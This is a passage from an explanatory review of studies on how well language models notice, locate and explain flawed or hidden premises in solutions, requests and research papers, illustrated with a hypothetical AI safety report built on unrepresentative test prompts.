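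The researchers took mathematics problems from four collections and had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, solve them step by step. From each collection they kept 50 solutions with the right answer and 50 with a wrong one, and used GPT-4o to insert errors into some of the correct solutions. They had o1-preview label each step's premises and errors. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and disagreed with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels.

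They also distinguished a step that is itself mistaken from an *accumulation error*, a step that would be correct if the earlier steps it relies on were correct. The version of the safety report with the miscounted total contains both. "The total is 5" is itself mistaken, because the four counts add up to 50. "The harm rate is 0.5 percent" is an accumulation error, because 5 out of 1,000 is 0.5 percent. A reviewer who treats the two alike may try to correct the division, which is already right, instead of the total.

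In the ordinary condition, a model read the question and all the steps so far, then classified the latest step. In the new condition, the model first identified the premises. It then judged the step's arithmetic separately and decided whether the step followed from those premises. Finally, a program went through the links and marked any otherwise correct step with a faulty premise as an accumulation error. On the wrong solutions to GSM8K, a collection of primary-school problems, the share of steps that two models classified correctly changed as follows:

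| Model | Kind of step | Everything so far | Premises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 95.8 percent | 94.2 percent |
| GPT-4o | Contains its own mistake | 48.2 percent | 55.1 percent |
| GPT-4o | Accumulation error | 13.2 percent | 44.9 percent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Correct | 96.8 percent | 88.8 percent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Contains its own mistake | 60.9 percent | 75.3 percent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Accumulation error | 12.0 percent | 57.5 percent |

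The largest gains are on accumulation errors, partly because once the model has recognised a mistake, the program can follow the links to every later step that depends on it. The results for steps with their own mistakes are more relevant to finding a false premise. Those improved by 7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 14 for Llama 3.1 70B.

The new condition also produced more false alarms in many cases. When GPT-4o reviewed correct solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, the share of steps it classified correctly fell from 98.6 to 91.8 percent. At these rates, a reviewer checking 1,000 correct steps would wrongly object to about 82 instead of 14, and a real mistake would be harder to pick out among the objections. On correct GSM8K solutions, however, GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly.

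For Llama 3.1 8B, the harm outweighed the benefit on MATH. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 to 51.0 percent on correct solutions and from 60.2 to 54.9 percent overall. It was also worse than Llama 3.1 70B at identifying premises. For three larger models, replacing their own lists of premises with o1-preview's made little difference.

This experiment comes close to changing only the text, but Mukherjee and colleagues also split the task into separate questions and added a program to follow the links, and these changes may explain some of the gain. We also cannot tell how much of the gain comes from adding the links and how much from removing irrelevant lines, which can distract a model even when they are correct. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may gain less from this help.

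Their method does not reveal hidden assumptions, because it chooses premises only from steps already written down. In the version of the report with unrepresentative prompts, no set of earlier lines is enough to support "the model is safe to release". A model that checked this sentence against only the test rate and the limit might detect the gap, but the researchers did not test this. The checking model would also still have to identify the missing assumption.

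Two other experiments, which controlled more strictly for differences between reviewers, show that changing the artifact can help or hinder the same reviewer. Models did better in *AbsenceBench* when placeholders marked the missing lines, but worse in *SWE-PRBench* when they received more of the surrounding material. Whoever added the placeholders, however, already knew where the gaps were.

### Training models to write out hidden premises

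If models could supply an argument's missing premises themselves, nobody would need to know in advance where those premises were missing. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a system that rewrites ordinary arguments as a conclusion and a list of premises, including unstated ones. They then trained models on the results.

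Their system has a model write out the argument and translate it into formal logic. A separate program checks whether the conclusion follows. The model then translates the formal version back into English and checks whether it is accurate, includes all the premises it needs and leaves out unnecessary ones. If the argument fails any of these checks, the model tries again. Arguments that contain a formal fallacy skip the validity check.

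The researchers applied this to 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, a newspaper column, websites and language models. The resulting versions had about eight premises on average, and about 41 percent of those premises did not appear in the original text. For arguments from a 2010 debating handbook, the figure was 52 percent.

Making an argument valid was easier than finding the premise its author relied on. An earlier system produced valid arguments every time, but a model that compared its versions with the new system's judged the new ones more faithful to the original in 79 percent of the cases where it had a preference. The earlier system often treated arguments from experience as if they were meant to be strict deductions. The new system still makes non-deductive arguments valid by adding the associated conditional, "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", so a critic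 learns little from some of the hidden premises it writes down.

Ryu and colleagues started with models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They trained some of these models on the rewritten arguments, then trained all of them on seven tasks, including judging arguments, answering legal questions and solving logic problems. The models that had seen the rewritten arguments did better on all seven tasks than those trained only on the tasks. On the legal questions, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 47.2 to 58.5, but several other gains were smaller than one point.

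In one task, models had to choose the correct unstated premise of an argument from a list. The smaller model improved from 86.5 to 90.8 percent, and a model with 8 billion parameters improved from 91.7 to 92.6 percent. But recognising a hidden assumption in a list is much easier than thinking of it.

Some of the improvement also came from training on more arguments, whether or not their premises were written out. On the logic problems, the smaller model scored 74.1 percent without extra training, 78.3 percent after training on the original arguments alone, and 79.0 percent after training on the rewritten versions. On the legal questions, training on the original arguments alone raised the smaller model's score by only 1.4 points, so the rewriting seems to have mattered more there. The larger model did slightly worse on the logic problems after training on the original arguments.

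Arguments with more hidden premises were not consistently more useful for training, as they should have been if practice at filling gaps were the main cause of the improvement. Those with many hidden premises helped most with choosing an unstated premise, while those with few helped most with logic problems, which usually state their premises. Training on fallacious arguments made the models worse on average. The researchers think this is because the tasks contained few fallacies, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who wants to train a model to find bad arguments.

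Training on rewritten arguments had mixed effects on models that could already follow instructions and received no further training on the tasks. One model's score on the legal questions fell from 65.4 to 61.8, although the model improved on five of the seven tasks. Another improved from 70.0 to 74.3 percent at choosing the unstated premise.

These experiments change the reviewer but not the text, so they show only indirectly whether a fuller text is easier to review. A more direct test would give the same untrained model some arguments as originally written and others with their hidden premises written out, then compare how often it found a false premise in each group. The result would depend on whether the system had written down the false premise.

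### Ten true assumptions and one missing one

The computer scientist John McCarthy ran into the problem of incomplete lists when he tried to give programs common sense. To plan a river crossing, a program needs a rule for when a rowing boat can carry people across. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. McCarthy could have added conditions until the rule was almost unusable, and someone would still have thought of another. Nobody can list every condition that a plan needs to succeed, which is known as the *qualification problem*.

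McCarthy (1996), in *Circumscription*, an online edition of a 1980 paper, describes how a program can act without a complete list of relevant facts by provisionally assuming that the facts it has are the only relevant ones. In a puzzle about crossing a river by boat, for example, it can assume that there is no bridge nearby because nobody has mentioned one. McCarthy calls such conclusions conjectures. The program can carry out its plan immediately or first look for further facts that might change it. A single new fact can overturn one of these conjectures, whereas adding a premise never makes a valid deductive argument invalid.

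Suppose the safety team writes down ten assumptions behind its report on the 1,000 prompts:

| Written assumption | How a reviewer could check it |
|---|---|
| 1. The graders agree on what counts as harmful. | Have two graders mark the same answers |
| 2. The graders read every answer to the end. | Have someone else reread the longest answers |
| 3. The software saved every answer. | Count the saved answers |
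| 4. The total is correct. | Add up the counts again |
| 5. The released model is the one the team tested. | Compare the two files |
| 6. The model will have the same settings after release. | Compare the two sets of settings |
| 7. A second run would give a similar rate. | Repeat the test |
| 8. The prompts cover every type of harm in the policy. | Compare the prompts with the policy |
| 9. The graders did not know which run they were marking. | Inspect the forms they used |
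| 10. The 2 percent limit applies to this model. | Read the policy |

In the version of the story where the test prompts are unrepresentative, all ten listed assumptions can be true. A reviewer could confirm them within a few days, even though 6 percent of the model's answers in use are harmful. The list omits the assumption that the rate of harmful answers in testing is close to the rate in use. The team could add ten more assumptions about grading and software and still leave that one out.

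The checks are more reassuring if the list was likely to include the false assumption. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the report depends on a false assumption, and a 60 percent chance that the list would include it if so. After confirming all ten items, the reviewer should lower the first estimate to about 15 percent. If the list had only a 10 percent chance of including the false assumption, the estimate should fall only to about 28 percent. The reviewer cannot find out how likely the list was to include it by counting the items or checking them more carefully.

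The lower figure seems more likely when the team writes the list itself. If the team had thought about long conversations, it would probably have included some in the test. The assumptions it writes down are likely to be ones it has already dealt with, and those it has never considered will be missing from both the test and the list. An outsider may write a more useful list, even though the team knows more about how it chose the prompts.

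A defender of the reduction can reply that the list does not have to name every condition. The single sentence "The rate in use is within one percentage point of the test rate" is false if anything makes the two rates differ by more than that, including long conversations, other languages and problems nobody has imagined. In the same way, "the boat will reach the other side" covers the oars, the rowlocks and everything else the crossing depends on.

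This reply is correct, and it shows that a short list can be complete. But a broad assumption is hard to check because it covers so much. The reviewer can confirm the ten narrow assumptions in days, but confirming the broad one may take months of data from real use. A reviewer with one week might reasonably start with the narrow ones, then report that ten of the eleven assumptions are true and that the last needs more data. That report would be accurate, but it could make the model sound nearly ready for release.

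The team could also write an assumption that is broader than the ten and easier to check than the eleventh, such as "the prompts resemble real conversations in their length, their language and what users do after a refusal". A reviewer with records of conversations with an earlier model could compare them with the prompts in an afternoon, and would notice that the prompts were all short, single questions in English. But the team has to know which features matter before it can write such an assumption, and this one still leaves out the documents that users paste in.

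## Do reviewers fail at noticing a flaw, locating it or explaining it?

Model reviewers fail most often at noticing a flaw, or at least at mentioning it, and they can usually explain the flaws they do mention. The evidence comes from experiments that keep the text the same and change the reviewer, its instructions or its hints. If a model misses a flaw but catches it in the same text when told to look, the text contained enough information and the difficulty was in the search.

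### Flawed requests for recommendations

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested whether models notice when a request depends on a premise that is false, missing or impossible to check. The researchers had two models write answerable requests for films, news, local businesses, sports products and books, then add one flaw to each of their own requests. The tested models received the flawed request, a summary of the user's history and some facts about the available items, with no warning that anything might be wrong. For example, a user asks for a book printed in type larger than 12 point, but the data do not include type sizes. A careless model recommends a book and invents its type size instead of saying that it cannot check.

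Eleven models answered 4,623 such requests and noticed the flaw 51.5 percent of the time on average. Two older Llama models noticed it only 19 and 23 percent of the time, and the other nine were all between 54 and 60 percent. When a model noticed a flaw, it was also scored on identifying the cause and on handling the flaw sensibly, for instance by asking a question or refusing. These scores averaged 0.84 and 0.79 out of 1, so Chen and colleagues concluded that models fail mainly at noticing the flaw.

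Three models graded the answers, and two graduate students checked a sample of 500. The students agreed with the models 95 percent of the time on whether an answer noticed the flaw, 88 percent on the cause and 71 percent on the handling, so the grades for noticing are the most reliable.

The scores for cause and handling cover only the flaws that a model noticed, which were probably the easier ones. The four groups of flaws in the benchmark support this suspicion. The last column below combines the two scores, again only for noticed flaws.

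| Group | What is wrong with the request | Noticed | Cause and handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | It leaves out something needed to choose | 10.0 percent | 0.59 |
| Inconsistent | It contradicts itself or the data | 62.9 percent | 0.90 |
| Unsupported | It depends on information the data do not contain | 76.8 percent | 0.80 |
| Boundary | It asks for something the system cannot or should not do | 67.2 percent | 0.90 |

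Models did worst on underspecified requests at every stage, so a model that learned to notice underspecification more often might still explain it badly.

The contrast between the 10 percent and the 77 percent helps explain why hidden assumptions are hard to spot. Something is missing in both groups, but the person who wants large type has mentioned type size, so a model can check the data for it and find that it's absent. With an underspecified request, nothing in the request or the data shows which detail is missing. The report on the 1,000 prompts has the same problem because it contains nothing about long conversations.

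However, some of the underspecified requests may not be flawed. In one pair, the user originally asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting and specifies a limit of at least 500 pounds. In the altered version, the user says only that the bench must support them and the plates. The data list a limit of 600 pounds for one bench and no limit for the other. A good shop assistant might simply recommend the first bench and mention the 600 pounds. Under the benchmark, the model is supposed to recognise that the request is incomplete, so the 10 percent figure partly reflects a disagreement about how complete a request has to be.

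The models rarely reported flaws that weren't there. When they were given the original, sound versions of 400 requests, only 0.55 percent of their answers reported a flaw, or about 24 out of 4,400. On the flawed versions of the same requests, they detected 49 percent of the flaws. They could therefore have flagged flaws much more readily before false alarms became a serious problem.

### Flaws that models notice but leave out

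Chen and colleagues could compare written reasoning with final answers for seven of the models. In about 79 percent of 31,172 responses, the reasoning identified a flaw, but in 27 percent of those cases the answer did not mention it. For underspecified requests, the reasoning identified the missing detail about 41 percent of the time, but in 73 percent of those cases the answer did not mention that it was missing.

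So some apparent failures to notice a flaw are failures to report it. The AI code reviewer that named defects in patches and still accepted them made a similar mistake. Someone who reads only the verdict can't tell the two failures apart, but they need different remedies. If a reviewer of the safety report has remarked in its reasoning that the prompts are all short questions, the team only needs to ask the reviewer to list its doubts. If the reviewer never had that thought, asking may not produce it. The list could also be long, because the low rate of false alarms applies to final answers, and the reasoning may contain many more unfounded doubts.

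More reasoning did not reliably help. Chen and colleagues sorted each model's responses by the length of the reasoning and divided them into ten equal groups. In the group with the longest reasoning, models identified 70 percent of flaws in their reasoning but only 39 percent in their answers. In the group just above the middle, the figures were 84 and 63 percent. The researchers call this an overthinking penalty. They controlled for the model, the type of flaw and the lengths of the request and the data, but some requests may have been harder in ways these controls missed, and harder requests probably lead to longer reasoning. They also capped outputs at 6,000 tokens, and the typical response in the longest group used nearly 4,900 on reasoning alone. If the cap included the reasoning, some models may have run out of space for a full answer.

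### Hints, from vague to exact

The simplest hint is an instruction to look for mistakes. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, tested its effect with FPBench, a set of 1,800 faulty programming tasks. They deleted an important premise from some tasks, deleted all the information of one kind (such as the constants) from others, and added a comment or hint that contradicted the code to the rest. Fifteen models attempted each task twice, once as it stood and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors before answering.

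On average, the 15 models reported 28 percent of the faults without the instruction and 65 percent with it, and every model improved. GPT-4.1 went from 23 to 81 percent, and o4-mini from 12 to 71 percent. The tasks were the same both times, so the models could already recognise many of the faults they had not reported. The instruction also made the answers longer, from an average of 314 to 554 tokens for GPT-4.1.

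Li and colleagues added the instruction only to faulty tasks, so their comparison does not show how often a model told to expect errors objects to a sound task. That rate matters to anyone who wants to use such an instruction routinely, because most tasks a programmer submits may be sound.

Missing premises were no harder to catch than misleading comments in this experiment. With the instruction, the models reported 68 percent of the deleted important premises and 61 percent of the misleading additions. This seems to conflict with the results for underspecified requests, possibly because a deletion from a programming task often leaves a visible gap. When Li and colleagues deleted information at random, 89 percent of the resulting code failed to compile. The safety report has no such gap, since it would read just as well if nobody had thought about long conversations.

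The same kind of instruction helps with research papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test in which Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 papers, each with one deliberate error. GPT-4 and other models struggled to find the errors when asked to review a paper, but did better when asked specifically to look for errors. A general review also has to cover matters such as clarity and originality, and *FLAWS* cites evidence that human reviewers also judge each criterion less well when they judge several at once.

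A more specific hint tells the reviewer which kinds of errors to look for. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Two models caught 12.1 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. They caught 22.2 percent when also told to check the numbers in the abstract against the results and the claims about figures against the figures. They still missed most of the errors, even though the instruction described many of them quite closely.

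A reviewer can also receive the candidate assumptions instead of having to find them. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collects 46 tasks on arguments, including one in which a model chooses between two possible *warrants*, unstated claims that connect a reason to a conclusion. Two of the larger models had F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.91 when they answered directly, while choosing at random would give about 0.5. The F1 score penalises both missed cases and wrong labels and has a maximum of 1.

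The same two models did much worse at naming fallacies. The best score was 0.51 on a collection of textbook fallacies and 0.13 on political debates, where models also had to mark the passage at fault. These scores are not directly comparable with the score for warrants, because the textbook task had 13 possible answers instead of two. Still, they suggest that a model can recognise a written statement of what an argument relies on but still be poor at describing what is wrong with an argument.

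Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their scores for choosing a warrant, to 0.67 and 0.55. Ajjour and colleagues attribute part of the drop to practical failures. One model often ran out of space before answering, in which case the researchers assigned it a random answer, and the other sometimes didn't follow the required format. The drop is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes a model worse at recognising assumptions.

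The most exact hint is the location of the error. Gladys Tyen and colleagues tested this in "LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location" (2024). They had people mark the first mistake in a model's step-by-step solutions to logic and arithmetic puzzles. GPT-4, the best model they tried, found it only about half the time. When given the location, a model could often reach the right answer by rewriting that step and continuing, without having to explain what was wrong with the old one. Correcting an error may therefore require less understanding than explaining it.

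For the safety report, the vaguest hint would be "check the premises", and a more specific one would be "check whether the test resembles real use". The specific hint would probably help more, but whoever writes it has already done most of the search. The vague hint is a more interesting test of the search reply because it contains no information about the flaw. Its success in FPBench shows that the search can sometimes be easy once a reviewer has a reason to start.

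### One error in a whole paper

A long text makes the instruction less effective. To measure this, Xi and colleagues built a set of 713 machine-learning papers with one inserted error in each. They had a model list each paper's main claims and then undermine one claim by altering one or more passages. Each error had to be a serious conceptual flaw that a reader could detect from the text alone. They then asked five models to look for errors in the altered papers and return up to ten suspicious passages in order of importance.

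| Model | Error in the first passage | Error in the first three | Error in any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0 percent | 19.2 percent | 39.1 percent |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9 percent | 16.3 percent | 35.2 percent |
| Grok 4 | 8.8 percent | 16.3 percent | 23.4 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 percent | 12.6 percent | 21.5 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 percent | 15.7 percent | 19.8 percent |

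Even the best model missed most of the errors. When GPT 5 included the right passage, it usually ranked other passages above it, so it had detected something but underrated its importance. A person who read only GPT 5's first choice for each paper would read about 11 passages for every inserted error they found. Reading the whole list would uncover four times as many errors but require reading about 22 passages for each. Some of the other passages may contain genuine mistakes from the original papers, so some of that reading could still be useful.

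These errors are harder than average, because Xi and colleagues discarded the easy ones. The five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the low scores cannot be due to a missing instruction, since every model was told to look for errors. A paper contains hundreds of statements that might be wrong, compared with only a few in a short programming task.

Alharbi's results suggest that the distance between the relevant parts of a paper also matters. One kind of inserted error contradicted itself within a sentence, such as a claim that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)" when the usual significance threshold is 0.05. In ordinary reviews without figures, the two models caught 67 and 28 percent of these errors. Another kind reversed the direction of a result, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when a table elsewhere shows that it rises. Neither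 model caught any of these. Each sentence looked fine by itself, so the reviewer had to compare it with the table.

Giving the models the figures did not help either, as they caught fewer errors with text and figures than with text alone. Half of the reviews written without the figures described them anyway. Alharbi counted an error as caught only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong, so the results don't distinguish a failure to notice an error from a failure to locate or explain it. Alharbi also tested only two older models that anyone can download.

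In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tried to improve the search. Their system keeps a log of the paper's claims, open questions and notes, and uses it to choose which section to read next. For example, if the introduction claims that a method works across domains, the system records the claim as unverified. If it then finds that the experiments cover only one domain, it marks the claim as weak. Every criticism in the final review must cite entries in the log.

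ProReviewer caught 27 percent of the errors in a benchmark of inserted logical errors, compared with 21 percent for the strongest alternative. In a separate check of its reviews, 98.3 percent of the points were supported by the log entries they cited, and 87.2 percent of those entries were faithful to the paper. So ProReviewer's explanations can be well supported and easy to trace even though it misses most of the inserted errors.

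A log of open questions could help with the safety report, because the system can log "Are these prompts like real use?" even though no sentence in the report raises it. But the system reads only the paper under review, so it would have to leave the question open or think of possible differences between the prompts and real use without seeing any real conversations.

Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which expert human reviewers also overlooked major errors and recommended accepting flawed papers. But neither Xi and colleagues nor Alharbi tested human reviewers on the same inserted errors, so their results do not show whether people would have done better.

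### Larger and smaller models

Using a larger model from the same family usually helps less than adding an instruction to look for flaws. The table compares how often larger and smaller models noticed faulty premises.

| Study and condition | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, no instruction | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 59 percent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 54 percent |
| Chen and colleagues, no instruction | Qwen3.5-397B: 59 percent | Qwen3.5-35B: 57 percent |
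| Chen and colleagues, no instruction | Llama 3.1 70B: 23 percent | Llama 3.1 8B: 19 percent |
| Li and colleagues, no instruction | GPT-4.1: 23 percent | GPT-4.1-mini: 31 percent |
| Li and colleagues, with instruction | GPT-4.1: 81 percent | GPT-4.1-mini: 79 percent |
| Li and colleagues, no instruction | Qwen3-235B: 30 percent | Qwen3-14B: 23 percent |
| Li and colleagues, with instruction | Qwen3-235B: 72 percent | Qwen3-14B: 56 percent |

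Without an instruction, no larger model in the table beat its smaller version by more than seven percentage points, and GPT-4.1 did worse than its smaller version. The instruction raised the same models' scores by 33 to 58 points. Size mattered more for the Qwen3 models with the instruction, as one would expect if the larger model is more capable but no more likely to use that capability unprompted.

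The difference between generations is larger than any of these. In Chen and colleagues' test, the newer models noticed more than twice as many flaws as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024, and one of them is only half its size. The Llama models were also the only ones tested that do not reason before answering, so training may explain more of the gap than size does.

Training can also make up for a model's smaller size in longer reviews. Fang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use their method, and it received a higher average score for review quality than other methods that used a 397-billion-parameter model. The score measures how specific, useful and well grounded a review is and how closely its rating matches human reviewers' ratings, but not how many errors the review catches.

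### Inserted errors and flawed framings

The main weakness of these studies is that the inserted errors tend to be local, as in CriticGPT's training. Alharbi used find-and-replace edits and kept evidence against each altered statement in the paper. Chen and colleagues introduced one flaw at a time and discarded requests in which several flaws competed. Both precautions make the scoring fair, but they leave out global structural flaws.

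Xi and colleagues allowed an error to affect several passages, which brings their test closer to testing for dispersed errors, but a model received full credit for pointing to any one of those passages. They also required that readers be able to detect the error from the text alone, which excludes assumptions that only outside facts could refute. Researchers inspected 118 of the inserted errors and rejected eight as invalid. The rejected cases, which were the most like a flaw in framing, restated the paper's assumptions, reframed a simplification in how it posed the problem, or drew attention to a limitation it already had.

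These methods would probably produce the version of the safety report with the miscounted total. To produce the other version, someone would have to replace the prompts instead of a sentence, and then decide how much the report should reveal about them. If reviewers were told that the prompts were short questions in English, they could compare this with what they knew about chatbots. With only "1,000 prompts" to go on, even an excellent reviewer could only ask what the prompts were.

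Collections of naturally occurring errors avoid some of these problems. Xi and colleagues mention two studies that use papers withdrawn by their authors. In one of them, people identified 91 errors in 83 papers by hand. But withdrawal notes are often vague about what went wrong. These collections also probably contain few badly chosen problems, because researchers have little reason to withdraw a correct paper on an unimportant question.

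Evidence about how models judge the choice of problem is more indirect. Xi and colleagues cite a study in which model reviewers focused on technical validity and largely overlooked novelty. Novelty is only one part of what makes a problem worth solving, but a reviewer has to look beyond the paper to judge it, as with a hidden assumption. Alharbi says that model reviewers identified surface weaknesses and missed conceptual ones, but gives no count.

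Answering the wrong problem is a related flaw. Of Aletheia's 63 mathematically correct answers to the Erdős problems, 50 addressed a problem that Erdős had not intended, and Aletheia's built-in checker had accepted all 50. These cases don't show how often the checker notices this flaw, because the mathematicians graded only answers it had already accepted. It may have rejected other answers because they misread the problem. Measuring its detection rate would require grading a sample of the rejected answers too.

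A better experiment would mix real plans or papers that experts have criticised for addressing the wrong problem with sound ones on similar topics. The same reviewer could examine each text first with a general request, then with an instruction to question the choice of problem, and finally with the experts' criticism placed among several false ones. If the reviewer did well only at the last stage, it could recognise a framing flaw but not think of one. The experts would sometimes disagree, so the researchers would need to record which criticisms most of them accepted.

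### What remains after a review

Reviews remove the errors that reviewers can find, so the errors that remain are harder to find. Xi and colleagues reproduced this on a small scale by filtering out easy errors. In the last stage of the filter, a fresh copy of the model that had inserted the errors searched the altered papers for errors. GPT 5 found 53 percent of its own errors that had reached this stage, and Xi and colleagues discarded them.

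In the main test, GPT 5 found 31 percent of the errors in the final set that it had inserted and previously missed. DeepSeek Reasoner found 28 percent of them, so a second attempt by the same model was about as useful as an attempt by a different one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, found 23 percent of the errors it had inserted and previously missed, while GPT 5 found 44 percent of them. The first attempt used the papers' source files and stricter scoring, while the second used PDFs, so some of the improvement may come from those changes.

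Missing an error once therefore does not mean that a model cannot detect it. A team that can run several reviews should do so, preferably with more than one model. The benefit depends on whether the reviewers miss different errors. Three reviewers who each find 39 percent of the errors would together find about 77 percent if they found them independently, but only 39 percent if they all found the same ones.

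Reviewers are more likely to miss the same flaw if they all search in the same way. Suppose three models each check whether the safety report's table, total, policy limit and conclusion are consistent. The second or third model may catch the miscounted total in one version even if the first overlooks it. But the numbers are consistent in the version with unrepresentative prompts, so all three models will miss the flaw unless one of them compares the test with how people use the chatbot.
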